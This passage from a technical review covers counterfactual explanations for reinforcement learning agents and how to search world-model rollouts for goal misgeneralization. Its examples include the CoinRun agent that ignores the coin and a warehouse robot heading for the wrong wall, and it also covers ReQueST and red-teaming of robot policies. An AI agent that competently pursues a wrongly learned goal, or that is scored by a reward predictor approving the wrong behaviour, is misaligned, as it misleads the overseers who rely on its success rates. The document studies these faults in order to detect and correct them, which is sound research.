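A changed state helps people find a cause only if they can see which difference matters. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked people which of two game-playing agents was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see. The faulty agent couldn't see the player's ship. The changed states generated for this agent never moved the ship, which was a clue that the ship's position didn't affect the agent's actions. Changed states picked from real recordings often showed the ship in a new place, because many things differ between two real moments of a game.

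The cause of a failure is harder to find in large systems. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares the methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme whose state has 38 features. GANterfactual-RL's changed states differed from the originals in about 26 features on average, and RACCER's in about 12. A user who sees 12 differences still has to guess which one changed the decision. Speed matters too, since someone dealing with a stuck robot can't wait long. RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation, and a faster version took 35. GANterfactual-RL took under a millisecond, but only after many hours of training.

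*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) looks for the smallest change to the state that would alter the agent's action, whether or not the agent could reach the resulting state. Its program changes one feature at a time, working outwards from the actual state, and checks the policy's action in each new state. In the warehouse, it would find that switching off the lamp is enough to change the turn. It also maps the connected region of states in which the action stays the same, which would show that people at the dock make no difference. RACCER would probably miss the lamp, because the robot can't switch it off and would have to wait until evening. STACHE can find the lamp only if it is on the program's list of features, and the search becomes slow when the region is large.

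### What a fair comparison would need

Changed states are likely to help where changed actions don't, because they can reveal the cause of a failure. On the morning the bulb was dead, the best changed action is to take the long aisle. This is correct, but it won't keep the robot from making the same mistake tomorrow. The changed state shows that the robot would have taken the long aisle if the lamp had been lit, so the supervisor knows to replace the bulb. A changed action is more useful to someone about to steer the robot by hand, since they couldn't work out which aisle is clear from knowing about the lamp. Users' preferences also seem to depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of rule-based smart environments, users weighed the simpler wording of causal explanations against the more practical content of counterfactual ones.

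The existing studies don't show which kind works better, because they also differ in what the control group saw and how they tested people.

| Study | What the comparison group saw | Explanation on screen during the test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, changed states | The failure, without an explanation | Yes | Large gain in naming causes |
| Huber and colleagues, changed states | The agent's actions, without an explanation | Yes | Gain in understanding strategies, none in choosing agents |
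| Gajcin and Dusparic, RACCER's changed states | Changed states from another method | No | Small gain in prediction, none in choosing agents |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, ACTER's changed actions | The same action to change, without the alternative | No | No gain in finding causes or remedies |

The large gains came from studies in which people could consult the explanation while answering and the control group had no explanation. ACTER's participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, and their control group had already seen part of the answer. Explanations based on changed states might have done no better under the conditions in ACTER's study.

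A fair study would use the same agents and failures for every group. One group would see only the failure, a second a forward rollout of the action they preferred, and a third a changed state. A fourth would see both the rollout and the changed state. A fifth would see an ordinary picture of a successful run, to check whether spotting the difference is enough. The agents should have trained in varied surroundings, and they should not have been deliberately overfitted to make them fail. The researchers should confirm each cause by changing it and rerunning the agent. Some failures should come from a false cue such as the lamp, and others from a consequence that people don't foresee, since forward rollouts may work better for unforeseen consequences.

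Participants would name the cause, state how confident they are, and choose from the available kinds of correction. The researchers would then apply that correction in the simulator and run the agent again in the situation where it failed and in others where it had worked. Replacing the bulb would pass both checks. Ordering the robot to take the long aisle permanently would fix the morning's failure but add two steps to every night trip. Finally, participants would face new failures without any explanation, to test whether they had learned something about the agent or had only copied the answer from the explanation.

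## Searching predicted futures for a wrongly learned goal

The supervisor learned about the lamp only after the robot had got stuck behind carts on three mornings. It would be better to find such a fault before the robot starts work. Engineers can look for one by running the policy in a world model, starting from situations the robot has never met, and watching where the robot goes. Post-hoc rollouts are good enough for this, as long as they are accurate.

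One fault to look for is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it in new situations. Suppose the packing station stood against the east wall throughout a robot's training. If someone moves the station to the middle of the floor, and the robot skilfully avoids every cart but carries its crate past the station to the east wall, it has learned the wrong goal. The lamp-following robot isn't a clear example, since it still heads for the packing station and only relies on a bad cue to choose its route.

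### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

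The agent's behaviour in training could not have revealed this. Let $R$ be a reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end of the level. In every training run $\tau$, the agent achieved either both or neither, so

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

An algorithm that learns from these rewards makes the same updates whichever goal the designer had in mind, however long training lasts. Someone who watched a million training levels could not tell an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs to the right. The agent learns whichever goal its network picks up more easily.

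Even after the coin has moved, the success rate can hide a wrongly learned goal, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

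The agent's own estimates don't reveal the fault either. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all, in which case moving the coin could hardly make the agent less certain.

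### A search procedure

Exposing a wrong goal requires situations where it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these distinguishing levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In such a level, at least one policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is not optimal for the intended one. A search for these levels in a world model could have six steps.

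1. List rival goals that would have earned about as much reward in training as the intended goal.
2. Find or generate starting states in which the goals recommend different behaviour.
3. Run the policy from each start in the world model several times.
4. Score how far the runs favour a rival goal over the intended one.
5. Have people who know the intended goal review the highest-scoring cases.
6. Recreate those cases on the real robot or in a trusted simulator.

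It is hard to list the rival goals an agent might have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more in their mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and some agents were trained in two stages with different objects. They then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

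Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices by giving each object a single score. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents also continued to value features of their first-stage goal after the second stage of training. A list of rival goals should therefore include each feature of the intended target and any goals from earlier training. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, which could suggest which of these goals to look for first.

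For the second step, engineers can create a starting state by editing a camera image. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an image generator to add objects to the view from a robot's overhead camera, and a version of the video generator Veo to fill in the matching views from the robot's other cameras. An automated search can also find starting states. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a program that makes small changes to an object's shape until a robot's policy fails badly, and tests on real robots reproduced some of the failures. That program searches for objects the robot can't handle, so it would have to be changed to search for disagreement between goals. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* uses a second policy to steer the agent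 into unusual states, which could also serve as starting states.

To score a start $s$ in the warehouse, let each run end when the robot reaches either the packing station or the east wall. Set $R = 1$ if it reached the station and $R' = 1$ if it reached the wall, with 0 otherwise. Over $n$ runs, the score is

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R'(\tau_i) - R(\tau_i)\right]$$

A score of 1 means the robot always went to the wall. A robot that gets stuck every time scores 0, which is right because getting stuck is a failure of skill and gives little evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing how probable a path is under an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path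 of an agent that got stuck. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Reviewers should see each case beside a rollout in which the station is in its old place. If the robot takes the same route in both, the station's position doesn't affect its route. They could also watch a what-if rollout that starts with a turn towards the station. If the policy then takes over and steers the robot back to the wall, the original route was probably not a chance wrong turn.

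If the last step confirms the fault, the same starts can help correct it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, however, found that standard training still produced the wrong goal in two of their three grid worlds until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. They also prove why rare cases can have so little effect. If the station is away from the wall in 0.2% of training starts, a robot that always drives to the wall loses at most 0.002 of a possible return of 1, so training that stops within 0.002 of the best result can leave the wrong goal in place.

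### How many alarms are real

Suppose that the robot's wrong goal would show in 0.2% of the starts it will meet at work. If an engineer draws 1,000 starts at random and the world model predicts every faulty run correctly, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

On average, two of the 1,000 runs will be faulty. But suppose the model also shows the robot going to the wrong place in 2% of the runs where the real robot would behave correctly. That produces $0.02 \times 998 \approx 20$ false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven reveals a real fault. Reviewers who check the first few and find nothing may dismiss the rest. Still, checking 22 cases on a real robot takes far less work than running 1,000 real trials.

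If the model shows only 30% of the real faults, perhaps because it tends to predict success, the chance of seeing at least one drops to 45%. Finding no faults in 1,000 random starts is then weak evidence that the robot has the right goal.

Repeating the rollouts removes false alarms that arise by chance, but not those that the model produces every time. Choosing starts where the goals differ, which is the first step of the procedure, helps more. For example, if an engineer who suspects the east wall generates 100 starts with the station moved, and the real robot would go wrong in half of them, there will be about 50 real cases and one false alarm.

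### ReQueST and automatic searches

Engineers can also have a program search for informative imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method for teaching an agent what people want before it acts in the real environment. The program generates imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A network called the reward model learns to predict these labels, and the process repeats. The finished agent plans its actions to maximize predicted reward.

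Each imagined trajectory $\tau$ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under a model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. There are four versions of the search objective $J$.

| $J$ rewards | What the trajectory may reveal |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among several copies of the reward model | Cases that the labels so far don't settle |
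| High predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour that is rare in the data |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Behaviour that nobody has considered |

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a map while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal during training, but in the opposite corner, near the trap, after deployment. The goal lay up and to the right of the training start, and the early reward model wrongly inferred that going further in that direction was even better, a mistake much like the one in CoinRun. The search for high predicted reward generated positions beyond the goal, the user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared. The deployed agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from real runs in the training environment failed 75%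 of the time.

ReQueST therefore caught something like a wrong goal before deployment, but under very favourable conditions. The "user" was a program that knew the true reward, Reddy and colleagues wrote the environment model by hand, and each imagined trajectory was a single jump to any point on the map. They also tested ReQueST on a car-racing game with a learned world model and 50-step trajectories. It again outperformed the alternatives, but realistic trajectories worked best in that game, whereas the map task required unrealistic ones.

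*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the approach with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, and 10 hours drawing curves that rated imagined videos from moment to moment. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors' mistakes caused nearly all of those falls. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

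When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall from the data, the deployed agent was about as safe as before. People could mark the approach to the edge as bad, so the model didn't need to show them a fall. Rahtz and colleagues note that this wouldn't work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the cup drops.

ReQueST searches over actions as well as situations, which makes sense for an agent that will plan with the reward model. To test a finished policy such as the CoinRun agent, one has to let the policy choose the actions and search only over starting states, or the search will show what could happen rather than what this agent would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search in this way during training. Their programs look for levels with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets:

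$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return under the intended goal. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the search selects more of them and the agent trains on them. The most flexible program, which could also edit levels and was given the best possible return, prevented the wrong goal in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When there were none at the start, the search could succeed only if its edits created some. When the program had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past results, it did worse than standard training in the most complex world, because the agent had rarely done well enough there to provide a good estimate.

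These searches used the game's real rules and its true reward. Searching predicted futures would mean replacing the rules with a world model, so the results would depend on how well imagined behaviour matches real behaviour.

### Do imagined and real results agree?

Many groups now use world models to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed. The Gemini Robotics Team compared such estimates with more than 1,600 real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *ViTacWorld* (2026) also compare imagined runs with real robots, while *PrimeSim* (2026) compares them with a conventional simulator. In all four studies, the policy reacts to images the world model generates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026), the world model instead receives action sequences that the policies have already produced, which is an easier test.

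| Study | What it compared | Agreement on success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy under four kinds of scene change, real robot | Correlation 0.86; imagined rates too low |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies, real robots | Correlation 0.989 |
| *ViTacWorld* | Three versions of a policy on four tasks, real robot | Correlation 0.863; average error 12.3 points |
| *PrimeSim* | Eight policies, simulator | Correlation 0.99; average error 2.8 points |
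| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, real robots, given actions | Correlation 0.983 |
| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, simulator, given actions | Rank correlation 0.937; average error 7.1 points |

These results are good enough for choosing between policies with the best models, but other models do much worse. The two models in *Learning What Actions Change* had correlations of only 0.30 and 0.33 with results from a real two-armed robot. After the extra training that the paper proposes, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.49. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they generated video in only two steps.

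Predicted futures can also understate or overstate success. *ViTacWorld* reports an imagined success rate for peeling cucumbers that was 26 points too low, whereas the comparison models in *DreamTrue* often showed completed tasks after failed grasps. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that helps a model tell success from failure. The method raised the model's probability of ranking a successful action sequence above a failed one from 0.712 to 0.849.

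Even a world model that correctly predicts the CoinRun agent's 59% success rate might not reveal that the agent ignores the coin. The model also has to predict the right kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on this, separating planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Rerunning the simulator itself changed the figures by only 6 points. A false-alarm rate of 2% therefore looks optimistic for current models.

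The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's real success rate changed sharply. The models underestimated the change in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced real success from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A search for a wrongly learned goal depends on this kind of comparison, in which a small change to the scene should produce a large change in the outcome.

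### What can go wrong with the search

If the world model was trained on data from the CoinRun agent's own training, it has no examples of the coin anywhere but at the end of the level. If a prediction starts with the coin in the middle, the model might erase the coin after a few frames or redraw it at the end, and the agent would then appear to collect it. A model like MuZero's, which represents only what helps to predict reward, value and policy, might not represent the coin at all. Training on a wide range of video should help, and the Gemini Robotics Team's model correctly predicted which kinds of scene change would most reduce its policy's performance. But the team also found objects appearing from nowhere in the predictions, which lasted only eight seconds, too short to reveal a goal that affects the agent's behavior only later.

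The model has to predict less for this search than for most other uses. It has to keep the coin visible and predict the agent's movement until the agent passes the coin, but not what happens when the agent touches it. A robot's direction is often clear before it touches anything, and contact is what these models predict least well.

Scoring the imagined runs with the learned reward predictor of an agent like Dreamer creates a different problem. The predictor learned from the same levels as the policy, so it may predict a reward at the end of the level whether or not the coin is there. The agent would then get a full score for running past the coin, and its estimated regret would be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the wrongly learned one call for different behaviour. The score should come from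 a check written for the intended goal, or from people who know what that goal is. A reviewer who doesn't know it might see only a skilful run to the end of the level.

The search can also find flaws in the world model rather than the policy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a real robot picked up a cloth and dropped it, but in the generated video it reached for the basket instead. A reviewer who saw only the video would conclude that the robot had the wrong target, when it actually had a weak grip. An automatic search makes this worse because it keeps the highest-scoring cases, and a model's errors can score as high as real faults. *Where World Models Break* (2026) shows that a search can target valid starting states from which a model's predictions reliably fail. Engineers could run such a search first and be more skeptical of apparent goal errors that come from the same regions.

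ReQueST's remedy, a penalty for unrealistic trajectories, can make a wrongly learned goal harder to find. If the probability $p$ comes from the training records, the penalty steers the search towards familiar situations, where the rival goals coincide. In the map experiment, ReQueST had to drop the penalty to learn about the trap. A better $p$ would reflect what the robot could plausibly meet at work, for example by using records from several warehouses.

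Finally, a search can confirm only the rival goals that someone thought of. In CoinRun, both "run to the right" and "run to the end wall" fit the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. A developer who had listed only "run to the end wall" would have been wrong about what the agent would do next.

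### The closest anyone has come

The Gemini Robotics Team's work comes closest to a successful search on a robot. In one imagined scene, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the policy went for a banana. The team watched the videos of scenes with unfamiliar objects and found that in a significant share of the failures, the policy likewise went for an object from its training. "Handle the familiar object" is a plausible rival goal because it would have matched the instructions during training.

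The policy may instead have lacked the skill to connect the word "brush" with the object. One test would be to offer it two unfamiliar objects and name one. If it reliably picked the named object, its choice of the banana would look more like a preference. The team recreated the scenes on real robots and confirmed that success with unfamiliar objects was low, but didn't report how often the robots reached for the familiar object.

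The team also searched for unsafe behaviour and confirmed several cases with real props. The policy touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. These cases show that a world model can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone is at risk. However, the policy was following its instructions in both, so they are not examples of a wrongly learned goal.

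No published study appears to have carried out the whole search, which would start with a list of rival goals, use a learned world model to find a misgeneralized goal, and confirm it with a real test before deployment. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin by hand in the real game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated the search but used the game's real rules rather than a learned model.

CoinRun would be an easy place to test this search, because the agent's wrongly learned goal is already known. Researchers could train one world model only on levels with the coin at the end and another on more varied video, run the same search in both, and check every future it flags in the actual game. They should also include a second agent that does seek the coin, to see whether the search wrongly flags it.
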